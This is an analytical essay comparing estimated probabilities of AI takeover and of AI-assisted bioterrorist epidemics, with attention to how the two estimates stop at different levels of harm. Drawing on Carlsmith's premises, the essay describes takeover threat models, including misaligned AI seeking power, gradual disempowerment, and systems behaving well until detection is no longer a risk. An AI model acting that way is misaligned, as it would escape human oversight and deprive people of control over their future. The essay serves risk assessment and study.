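# Comparing AI takeover with mass-casualty misuse when the two chains end at different points

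## The two chains and where each one stops

Writers on the dangers of advanced AI mostly worry about takeover and misuse. In an AI takeover, developers build capable systems with goals nobody intended, and those systems permanently take control of the future from humanity. In misuse, AI helps a person or group who already wants to do harm do more of it. The example discussed most often in published work is an epidemic. Governments, companies and funders would like to know which danger is larger, and one way to find out is to break each into a chain of steps, estimate the probability of every step, and multiply those probabilities.

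The two resulting probabilities are usually for different outcomes. The takeover chain ends with humanity permanently losing control, while the misuse chain ends with a large number of deaths but most people still alive. A chain's *endpoint* is the outcome at which it stops and to which its final probability refers. If two chains have different endpoints, the one with the higher probability may be the smaller danger.

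Mixed endpoints appear in prominent statements about AI risk. In May 2023 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). For AI, the statement names the worst possible outcome, extinction, while pandemics and nuclear war are kinds of event that can kill thousands of people or, conceivably, everyone. Taken literally, the statement is harmless, because it calls only for priority and doesn't claim that the risks are equally likely or equally bad. The press release's headline was less careful and made a claim about size by putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War".

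Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the American policy research institute RAND, called pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom" in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an opinion piece for Scientific American. For AI, his team had set the standard at "a complete wipeout of our species" and put aside global catastrophe and the collapse of society as too little. He did not hold pandemics and nuclear war to that standard. Nuclear war would not have met it, since he judges in the same article that even launching every existing warhead would most likely leave survivors. Perhaps he meant only that plagues have happened and warheads exist, whereas AI doom is speculative. That is a fair point about evidence, but it doesn't show which risk is greater.

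### The takeover chain

The best-known worked version of the takeover chain is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises about the world by 2070 and gave each a credence, or subjective probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Premise, in plain words | Credence |
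|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would do for them. | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, in the situations they actually meet, are much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% |
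| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (in 2021 dollars). | 65% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers practically all of humanity. | 40% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%.

Most of the doubt is about premises 3 and 5. On premise 3, Carlsmith expected a fully safe system to be very hard to build, but he was much less sure this was true of a system that merely behaves well in practice, and he thought ordinary testing would expose many problems before deployment. He doubted premise 4 mainly because smaller failures would come first and serve as warnings, and because companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

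When he put low and high values into the premises, the total probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He also worried that splitting an argument into more premises tends to produce a lower number, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but he admitted that this proved little because he was used to thinking in terms of the six. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, so the product is a lower bound.

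These figures are now out of date, though the structure of the argument has lasted better. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total to more than 10%, without saying which premises he had revised. Late in 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the probability that the technology ends up "destroying the entire future of the human species" in double digits. Premise 1 has aged the most. Its 65% by 2070 was plainly an old forecast by September 2026, when Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quoted OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman on models "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities".

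Premise 4 already contains a disaster, which matters a good deal for comparisons with misuse. A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, by Carlsmith's reckoning, and he cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. The takeover chain therefore passes through a large but survivable harm before it reaches the permanent one. He gave only 40% to the step between them, remarking on the "very big difference" between the two. If he had stopped at premise 4, the same credences would have given him about 13.5%, but he continued because his question was about existential catastrophe.

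(The threshold in premise 4 is in money, not lives. AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage by theft and sabotage and kill hardly anyone, so premise 4 is not a ready-made counterpart to a deadly attack.)

### The misuse chain

In general terms, the misuse chain starts with someone who wants to kill a great many people. They acquire the capability, with AI supplying knowledge or skill they lacked. They produce a weapon and release it before anyone stops them, and many people die.

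*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, quantifies one version of the misuse chain. It considers individuals or very small groups, not states or large organisations, attacking with a contagious virus. The model has six quantities: the number of people of each relevant kind, the share who could make such a virus, the share the authorities would catch or stop, the share who would try in a given year, how often an attempt would grow into an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill.

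Righetti estimated the yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack at 0.15% without AI's help. The estimate rises to about 1% if AI systems give substantial practical help with both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody adds new safeguards. The 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) reviewed the model, and their median estimates were a little lower, at 0.1% without AI's help and 0.6% with it.

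The last of the six quantities in Righetti's model is the death toll, which he put at 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The model has no term for whether governments hold together, whether the disease reaches isolated populations, or whether survivors rebuild. Stopping at the death toll made sense for Righetti's purpose, which was to turn the results of tests on AI models into a figure that a company or government could compare with a threshold, such as the $100 billion of damage that OpenAI's safety framework uses to mark severe harm.

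Comparing the 1% directly with Carlsmith's 5% is misleading. The 1% is a yearly rate for lone attackers, while the 5% covers all misaligned AI systems over the whole period to 2070. A careful reader will probably notice those differences, because they are visible in the units and definitions. The difference in endpoint is easier to miss, because people call both figures "the risk". Even the top of Righetti's range, 10 million deaths, is about one in 800 people now alive, whereas Carlsmith's figure is for the permanent loss of humanity's future.

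### Levels of harm

Comparing the chains properly takes a vocabulary for the outcomes along the way.

| Level of harm | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Mass-casualty event | An event that kills very many people, from thousands to millions, without threatening humanity as a whole |
| Global catastrophe | Harm on a world scale; forecasters often draw the line at the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years |
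| Extinction | The death of all humans; some forecasts count a population below 5,000 |
| Unrecoverable collapse | Loss of civilisation from which the survivors never rebuild |
| Permanent disempowerment | Humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, whether or not people survive |
| Existential catastrophe | The permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent disempowerment |

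Authors use the same words for different thresholds. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) also set the threshold for a catastrophic risk at about 10% of the world's population, but they count people *affected*. One of their examples is the 1918 influenza, the worst pandemic of the twentieth century, which killed 50 to 100 million people, or about 3% to 6% of the 1.8 billion then alive. It qualifies as a catastrophe under their definition but falls well short under one that requires 10% of people to die.

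A global catastrophe differs from a mass-casualty event in size, but an existential catastrophe differs in kind, because nothing later can make up the loss. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012), one of the papers that established the term, counts as existential any risk that threatens either premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable development. The word "premature" matters because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, and an extinction that comes as late as physics allows is not a catastrophe in any sense that bears on decisions. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Existential catastrophe*, a collapse qualifies only if it is both global and irreversible,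 so a global collapse followed by recovery is a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

Extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent disempowerment all count as *permanent outcomes*, and Bostrom regards extinction and the other ways of losing the future as comparably serious. But they are different events, and evidence for one may be nearly useless for assessing another.

Vermeer calculates in Scientific American that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, so extinction depends on who remains, where they live, and whether the cause of death can reach them. In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but never rebuild civilisation. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably recover even from complete collapse, so anyone who claims otherwise needs to explain what would prevent it.

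Permanent disempowerment need not involve many deaths. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, replied to Vermeer with an example from the Second World War. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* puts this at about 0.01% of the population killed for a complete loss of control. The example shows that conquest can require few deaths, and that the number of people an AI could kill is the wrong test for whether it could take over. It is weaker evidence that the loss of control would be permanent. The Netherlands was free again five years later because powerful states outside it were still fighting, so permanent disempowerment requires that nobody is left who could free the conquered.

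Carlsmith expects an AI takeover to last because capable AI systems with goals of their own would actively defend it. He contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't act to prevent its removal. A virus likewise can't plan to prevent recovery, and the attacker who released it may have no such plan either.

Permanent disempowerment can also come long before any deaths it leads to. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, another Effective Altruism Forum piece, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's view that the catastrophe happens when humanity's potential is destroyed, even if the visible disaster comes later. If AI systems took irreversible control and killed everyone a century later, the existential catastrophe would date from the takeover. A misuse chain that ends with a death count has no step for that moment. To reach a permanent outcome,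 it needs one more term, the *continuation probability*, which is the chance that harm of a stated size leads to a stated permanent outcome.

### What people mean by "doom"

Public discussion uses a single word for most of these levels. Researchers give estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in disaster, but Axios found in September 2026 that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Axios still listed the figures together: 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10 to 20% from Hinton, and 10 to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, whose range was for "a catastrophic outcome". Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, gave no figure but thought doom much less likely than "a nuclear Holocaust", which compares an undefined AI outcome with a nuclear war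 of unstated size.

The warnings by Anthropic researchers that set off that week's coverage had the same loose wording. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) collected three of them. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, wrote that no other human activity "poses this level of danger", a ranking that includes nuclear arsenals and biological weapons but gives no endpoint for either. Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Evan Hubinger was the most exact, putting the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That figure is consistent with Amodei's 10 to 25%, but the two men might still disagree widely, because a catastrophic outcome, unlike the one Hubinger described, can leave billions of people alive.

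## What the missing steps do to the arithmetic

Most disasters come nowhere near killing everyone. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, put this down to three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from growing to a global scale. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone, and much of it comes from plain geography, since people live scattered over the planet and some of them go months without outside contact or keep several years' worth of food. A danger causes extinction only if it gets through all three layers, so its probability is

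p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the danger causes a catastrophe at all, g is the probability that this catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction. Because g and e are each conditional on the step before, the multiplication doesn't require the layers to be independent.

A misuse estimate that ends with an epidemic is roughly an estimate of c. The match is inexact because Righetti's figure already includes a one-in-five chance that a released virus takes off, and some of the failures to take off would be due to quarantines and other measures that belong to the response layer. Comparing such a figure directly with a probability of extinction in effect sets both g and e at 100%. With invented values of 30% for c, 10% for g and 5% for e, p is 0.15%, or 1/200 of c.

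The omission is harmless in some settings. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that halving any one of the three factors halves p, so the relative change is what matters. A company choosing between two safeguards that both make attacks rarer can ignore g and e, because they are the same under either safeguard and cancel out. They do not cancel when the company compares an epidemic with a takeover, because a takeover has later steps of its own.

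The formula also has a gap on the takeover side. It covers extinction, including the slow kind in which civilisation collapses, never recovers, and some later disaster finishes off the survivors. It doesn't cover a humanity that lives on under the permanent control of AI systems. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give an identity that does:

P(E) = p_cat × (1 − Q_cat) + P(E without the catastrophe)

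E stands for any of the three permanent outcomes, and p_cat is the probability of a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe. Q_cat is the probability that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes after that catastrophe, so 1 − Q_cat is the continuation probability. The last term is the probability of a permanent outcome without such a catastrophe.

This follows from the rules of probability and holds for any numbers, though Sienicki and Sienicki supply none. Q_cat requires humanity to avoid all three outcomes, so a study showing that some people would survive addresses only one of them. Failure to recover by a given date also does not show that recovery is impossible.

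For a lone attacker with a virus, the last term is practically zero, because the virus can lead to a permanent outcome only through a catastrophe. For takeover it may be large, because AI systems could take power without first causing a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki's example is a gradual handover, in which people delegate one decision after another to AI systems until they have no realistic way of taking the power back. Carlsmith also noted that a misaligned system could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services, and that it might behave well long after deployment because openly seeking power wasn't yet worth the risk of detection.

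Carlsmith's six premises miss some of these cases because premise 4 requires a trillion dollars of damage. He said he would probably add "a percentage point or two" to his 5% for power-seeking scenarios that don't strictly fit the premises. This addition is the closest thing in his report to an estimate of the last term, though it also covers scenarios that don't fit for other reasons.

### One comparison worked through

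Righetti defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a transmissible disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. His central death toll, 2.5 million, is far above that threshold but only about an eighth of the 20 million excess deaths he attributes to Covid-19. His figure of 1.0% a year assumes that AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who can do the laboratory work, and that it helps produce attack plans that an expert panel would grade as satisfactory.

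Carlsmith's figure runs to 2070. From 2025, when Righetti's report came out, that is 45 years. If the annual probability stays at 1.0% throughout, the chance of getting through all 45 years without such an epidemic is 0.99 multiplied by itself 45 times, or about 64%. The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − 0.99^45 ≈ 36%

Set against Carlsmith's 5%, misuse now looks seven times as likely as takeover. But the two figures still have different endpoints.

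If the takeover chain stops at premise 4, its probability is about 13.5%, and the misuse probability is still nearly three times as high. So based on these two sources, lone-attacker epidemics are the more likely cause of a large but survivable disaster.

To compare at the permanent level, the misuse chain needs a continuation probability, here called k. If each epidemic has a probability k of leading to a permanent outcome, the yearly probability of such an outcome is 1.0% × k. Carlsmith's product, 5.1% before rounding, is equivalent to a constant yearly probability of about 0.117% over 45 years. The two are equal when

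k = 0.117% ÷ 1.0% ≈ 12%

With everything else in both estimates held fixed, misuse is the larger permanent risk only if more than about one in eight or nine of these epidemics would lead to a permanent outcome. At a k of 1%, misuse has a 0.4% chance of causing a permanent outcome over the 45 years, and takeover is more than ten times as likely. At a k of 5%, the chance from misuse is 2.2%. At 25%, it is 10.7%, double the takeover figure.

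(Dividing 5.1% by 36% gives 14% instead of 12%. That answers a slightly different question, namely how likely a permanent outcome would have to be given at least one epidemic in the whole period. The two answers differ because there is roughly a 7.5% chance of two or more epidemics, each with its own chance of continuing.)

Carlsmith's continuation probability, from a trillion dollars of damage to existential catastrophe, is 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%. It is hard to see why an epidemic would be equally likely to continue, because the 38% describes a world where capable systems are already seeking power and have already beaten some of the defences against them, while an epidemic is a disease that people are trying to stop. If the 38% did apply to an epidemic, misuse would come to almost 16%, far more than takeover.

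Righetti's range of death tolls gives a rough ceiling on k. Its upper end is 10 million deaths, half the toll of Covid-19, and if that is the 95th percentile, at most one epidemic in twenty is larger. If every larger epidemic led to a permanent outcome and no smaller one did, k would be at most 5%, well below 12%, even though the assumption about larger epidemics is far too pessimistic. So on these central figures, takeover is the larger permanent risk.

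The central figures are shaky, however, and the break-even value moves a long way with them.

| Yearly chance of an epidemic | Takeover by 2070 | Break-even continuation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% (Righetti's central estimate) | 5.1% | 12% |
| 0.6% (median of his reviewers) | 5.1% | 20% |
| 0.15% (bottom of his range) | 5.1% | 78% |
| 13% (top of his range) | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| 1.0% | 1% (Carlsmith's low case) | 2% |
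| 1.0% | 10% (the floor of his 2022 update) | 23% |
| 1.0% | 40% (his high case) | none: even certain continuation gives only 36% |

At 13% a year, an epidemic within 45 years is almost certain, and fewer than one in a hundred would have to continue through the missing steps to reverse the ranking. Righetti's estimate also covers only lone attackers, and he suggests treating it as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at that level. Larger groups might attack more often or cause bigger epidemics. On central estimates, the calculation therefore settles how takeover compares with lone attackers, but not how it compares with misuse as a whole.

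### Three ways to repair the comparison

The break-even calculation **extended the misuse chain** but left k unknown, and a full version needs an estimate of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk shows one way to keep the estimates separate. In a survey of ways people might misuse transformative AI, it rates how likely each scenario is, and separately rates the chance of existential catastrophe if the scenario occurs, with 10 standing for certainty. A reader who disagrees with one rating can change it and keep the other. The ratings aren't probabilities, but separating them prevents a likely and survivable scenario from being mistaken for an existential one.

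A single value of k obscures large differences between events, because the probability of continuation rises with an event's size. Righetti's model counts both an epidemic that kills 20,000 people and one that kills 500 million as epidemics. Suppose 95% of epidemics have no chance of continuing, 4% have a 1% chance, and the largest 1% have a 20% chance. The average k is then 0.24%, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the largest 1% of epidemics, so an estimate based on the typical epidemic would miss nearly all of the permanent risk.

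Righetti had the same difficulty with deaths. In the historical distributions he consulted, average death tolls were mostly between 1 million and 4.5 million, but much of that average came from a small chance of epidemics killing more than 100 million people. Without those epidemics, the averages dropped to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. His forecasters, especially the subject experts, thought deliberate epidemics of that size were much less likely than the historical pattern implied.

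In his more severe scenario, AI or other tools also help to discover more dangerous viruses. The yearly probability of an epidemic rises only a little, to 1.3%, so someone watching only that figure would hardly notice the change, but the central death toll rises to 10 million and the top of the range to 100 million. The break-even value falls only slightly, from 12% to 9%, while the true value of k might be many times higher because the largest epidemics are so much larger.

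Extending the chain also adds uncertainty to an already uncertain estimate. Estimates from Righetti's reviewers spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the yearly probability of an epidemic, and three for expected deaths. Adding a step with no direct precedent will presumably widen the range further.

The layers of defence can also interfere with each other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of traffic restrictions during a pandemic, which may slow both the spread and research on a treatment. They also warn that two global catastrophes in close succession might cause extinction when neither would alone. A calculation that gives each epidemic its own independent chance of continuing leaves this out.

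The continuation probability, k, is a poor measure of progress because a safeguard can raise it while lowering the permanent risk. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a safeguard may prevent mostly recoverable catastrophes, leaving the remaining ones worse on average. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% and one in ten catastrophes is permanent, so the permanent risk is 2%. A safeguard then cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%, but one in five is now permanent. k has doubled, yet the permanent risk, which is the product of the two probabilities, has fallen to 1.6%.

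**Shortening the takeover chain** is attractive mainly because it avoids any guesses about recovery and permanence, but premise 4 measures harm in dollars and Righetti's model measures it in deaths. Righetti converts his estimate of 12,000 extra expected deaths a year into roughly $100 billion by valuing a life at about $8.75 million, a figure from American government practice. At that value, a trillion dollars corresponds to about 114,000 deaths, close to the bottom of his range of tolls. His central epidemic, at 2.5 million deaths, would come to about $22 trillion before counting any economic damage.

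So if money is the measure, the 13.5% and the 36% are more comparable than they look. But while deaths can be converted into dollars, a trillion dollars of damage from an AI failure doesn't imply that anyone died. Carlsmith's threshold also applies to the damage misaligned systems cause *collectively*. Fifty separate failures at $20 billion each would satisfy premise 4, but fifty outbreaks of 2,000 deaths each would not count as one epidemic in Righetti's sense.

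More seriously, shortening the takeover chain leaves out the part of takeover that worries people most, along with every takeover that happens without a prior disaster. A government preparing for emergencies over the next decade may reasonably accept that, but the shortened comparison can't show which danger is more likely to end humanity's prospects.

**Comparing both at every level of harm** keeps what each of the other repairs discards and makes the gaps in the evidence hard to overlook.

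| Level of harm | Takeover, by 2070 | Lone-attacker epidemics, over 45 years |
|---|---|---|
| Large but survivable disaster | 13.5% ($1 trillion of damage) | 36% (more than 10,000 deaths) |
| Global catastrophe (at least 10% of humanity dead within five years) | no figure | no figure |
| Permanent outcome | 5.1% | 5.1% if k is about 12%; less if k is lower |

Neither source covers the middle row. Filling it from other sources is harder because global catastrophic risks "lack a single crisp definition", according to the review *Extinction of the human species*.

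An epidemic has to pass through the upper levels to reach the bottom one, so the probabilities in its column can't rise from one row to the next. But takeover can skip the middle row, since people can lose control of the future without a tenth of them dying. Its probability could therefore be higher in the last row than in the row above. A forecaster who asks only how likely AI is to kill 10% of humanity may miss much of the takeover risk.

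Comparing the two risks at several levels may give no single answer, which is a problem for anyone who has to choose between them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes such a choice. If developers fail to align artificial general intelligence, they risk disempowerment; if they succeed, they may give people a powerful means of doing harm. The paper argues that the two dangers trade off in practice, because some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier. It calls both outcomes "catastrophic", but that word alone can't settle the choice. A technique might, for example, lower the chance of permanent takeover by one percentage point and raise the chance of a deadly epidemic by five. It is not worth using if the only measure is the chance of a deadly epidemic. If the measure is permanent outcomes, it is worth using as long as fewer than one in five of the extra epidemics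 would lead to one.

All three repairs work only if the two estimates also match in respects other than the endpoint, most obviously time span. Righetti's estimate is 1% over one year, and the same annual rate gives 36% over 45 years and 87% over 200. Only the 45-year figure can be compared with a forecast for 2070. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) criticises a related confusion, in which writers calculate the value of reducing existential risk from cumulative risk over a long time instead of the risk in a particular period.

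Even with matching dates, a constant rate is a crude assumption. Safeguards may improve, AI may improve faster, and the help Righetti describes may not have been available in every year since 2025. A constant rate fits takeover even less well, because the danger depends on how capable AI systems are and so may be concentrated in a few years.

The two estimates' conditions also need to match. Righetti's 1.0% a year assumes AI's help, while Carlsmith's 5.1% allows for a 35% chance that sufficiently capable AI won't be feasible by 2070. Assuming it will be feasible raises the takeover estimate to 7.9% and the break-even value of k to 18%. Righetti puts the yearly risk without AI's help at 0.15%. Subtracting this to isolate the risk AI adds leaves 0.85% a year and, with Carlsmith's original total, a break-even value of 14%. Each adjustment slightly favours takeover when comparing permanent outcomes.

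Neither the many steps in takeover nor the two extra factors that misuse needs to become a permanent risk show that the outcome is unlikely, because the result depends on how probable each step is. Ten steps at 99% each multiply to about 90%, while a single step at 5% cuts a probability by a factor of twenty. Carlsmith's sixth premise, at 95%, lowers his total only from 5.4% to 5.1%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid hitting the Earth. If it causes a catastrophe, the catastrophe will very probably be global, so g is close to 1 and including it changes almost nothing. The extra steps in the misuse chain matter because an epidemic that kills a few million people is very far from certain to pass them.

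### The reverse error

The same mistake can also exaggerate the expected harm from takeover, when someone multiplies the probability of a lesser AI incident by the severity of extinction. Using Carlsmith's numbers, someone might reason that misaligned AI has a 13.5% chance of doing a trillion dollars of damage and could kill all 8 billion people, so the expected loss is more than a billion lives. But the 13.5% is his probability for the trillion dollars of damage, not for extinction. His probability for permanent disempowerment is about 5%, and even that outcome doesn't entail that anybody dies.

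In this example the probability is too high by a factor of 2.6. With smaller incidents the exaggeration has almost no limit, because minor AI failures are close to certain and the same arithmetic would make extinction close to certain too. People seldom write the calculation out. More often they list recent incidents and then warn about human extinction, leaving the reader to do the multiplication.

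Engineers have a standard guard against this, a grid in which each cell pairs a likelihood with a severity. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance on assessing hazards, describes such a grid. In one example, the likelihood is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year at a single site, and the severity is between one and ten "Fatalities and Weighted Injuries". That likelihood applies only to accidents of that size. Neighbouring bands typically differ by a factor of ten, so moving from ten deaths to 8 billion crosses about nine of them, and an analyst would need to estimate a new likelihood for 8 billion deaths.

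Writers can make the same error with misuse by applying Righetti's 1.0% to a pandemic that kills most of humanity. His figure is for an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, and he makes no claims beyond the range of death tolls his model allows.

A lesser incident could raise the estimated chance of takeover by showing that misaligned systems exist and get deployed, or lower it by provoking a response. Carlsmith thought it plausible that AI systems would steal money, seize control of infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale, and that humans would contain them. Such failures could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents contributed to a retreat from nuclear power in countries like the United States. He also thought these responses might fail, especially if AI capabilities advanced very fast or if safer systems were less competitive.

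*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further. It grants that past breakthroughs and catastrophes offer qualitative insight, but argues that extinction from AI is too unlike any past event for anyone to derive its odds from history. If that is right, the argument rules out the reverse error and also undermines Carlsmith's 5%. k has a similar weakness, because no epidemic has ever ended civilisation, so there is no record from which to calculate the odds.

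## Forecasts that ask about several levels of harm

We can't estimate k from history, so the next best source is forecasters' guesses. One way to get an estimate is to ask the same people how likely a danger is to cause a large disaster, such as an epidemic that kills at least a million people, and how likely it is to cause extinction, then divide the second answer by the first. An epidemic that kills everyone also meets the lower threshold, so if a person's answers are consistent, the quotient is their probability that such a disaster would lead to extinction if it happened. Few surveys have asked both questions, and the most useful ones are old.

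*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal questionnaire from a conference in Oxford that July. Participants gave their best guess at the chance that each disaster would reach each of three death tolls before 2100. The table below shows the median answers, and its last column divides the chance of extinction by the chance of a million deaths.

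| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 million dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 7% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 4% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
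| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.08% |

On these answers, an engineered pandemic is three times as likely as AI to kill a million people and twice as likely to kill a billion, but AI is two and a half times as likely to kill everyone. A billion people was about 15% of humanity in 2008, so the order reverses somewhere above the 10% threshold that later forecasters have used for a global catastrophe.

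Neither row matches its chain exactly. An engineered pandemic could come from a government programme or a laboratory accident as well as from an attacker, and the question was not about help from AI. The AI row counts only deaths, so it excludes any takeover that leaves everyone alive.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results cautiously. They left out blank answers, although some may have meant zero, and they suspected several biases, including judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. People who travel to a conference on global catastrophes are also probably more worried than most.

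### Dividing one median by another

The last column of the table is only a rough continuation probability, because it divides one median by another, and the two medians may come from different forecasters. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla forecast the same danger. Anna gives 2% for a catastrophe and 2% for extinction, Ben gives 10% and 0.1%, and Carla gives 30% and 3%. The median for catastrophe is Ben's 10% and the median for extinction is Anna's 2%, so the ratio is 20%. But Anna's own ratio is 100%, Ben's is 1% and Carla's is 10%.

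The better method is to calculate each person's ratio first and then take the median, which here is 10%. That requires the individual answers, and most summaries give only the medians. In the 2008 figures, different people may also have left different boxes blank. The two medians for AI could both be 5% even if no participant held the view they seem to imply, that any AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. Some participants may have held it.

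Two more limits apply even to a single careful forecaster. If a catastrophe in 2095 led to extinction in 2110, only the catastrophe would fall inside the forecast period. The ratio also leaves out a plague that some people survive but from which civilisation never recovers.

The ratios are still of some use. Errors of this sort could easily turn 7% into 15%, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.08% for natural pandemics and 50% for AI.

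### The drop from catastrophe to extinction

Fourteen years later, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger and more careful exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, and then revised them. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, the institute paid participants partly for predicting what other participants would say, and it also rewarded persuasive arguments.

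Forecasters in the tournament estimated the chances of catastrophe (at least 10% of humanity dying within five years) and extinction (a population below 5,000). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that, for all dangers combined, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The figures for individual dangers are more useful for this comparison.

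| Danger, by 2100 | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Natural pathogens | Biorisk experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1.2% |
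| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |

Both groups give AI a higher probability than engineered pathogens at both levels of harm, so the order doesn't change between levels as it did in 2008. For superforecasters, the ratio of the AI forecast to the pathogen forecast grows from less than 3 to 1 for catastrophe to 38 to 1 for extinction, while for experts it shrinks from 4 to 1 to 3 to 1.

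The groups therefore disagree about whether a catastrophe from engineered pathogens is less likely than an AI catastrophe to end in extinction. Judging by the ratios, superforecasters thought that about one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, but only one in eighty catastrophes from engineered pathogens. Experts thought extinction was slightly more likely after a pathogen catastrophe than after an AI one. Any estimate of k from this tournament depends on which group's forecasts are used.

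Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* also reports forecasts on a third question, whether an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, within five years. The superforecasters' median was 4% and the biorisk experts' was 10.25%. Raising the threshold from 1% of humanity to 10% cuts the superforecasters' figure to a fifth and the experts' to a little under a third, so the two groups do not differ much on that step. Nearly all of their disagreement is about whether a disease that had killed 800 million people would also kill the other 7 billion.

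(The 1% forecasts came out of the tournament proper, after months of argument. The organisers kept the other two pathogen questions out of the discussion because they feared that written reasoning might spread dangerous information, so participants answered those in surveys before and after, without giving reasons.)

The expert side of this disagreement rests on very few people. Fourteen biorisk experts, eight of them graduate students, entered the tournament, and seven answered the final survey. The median of seven answers is the fourth highest. If that answer had been 0.7% for extinction instead of 1%, the ratio for pathogens would have been 23%, below the 25% for AI, and the two groups would have agreed about which ratio was higher. The experts' ratios for AI and for pathogens also come from different people.

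There were far more superforecasters, 73 in the final survey, but their estimate of extinction from engineered pathogens fell by an order of magnitude over the tournament, while their estimate of catastrophe stayed in the same range. Williams also found the fall among people who took both surveys, so dropouts don't explain it. The ratio of 1.3% is therefore partly a result of the tournament, and participants never discussed these particular questions there.

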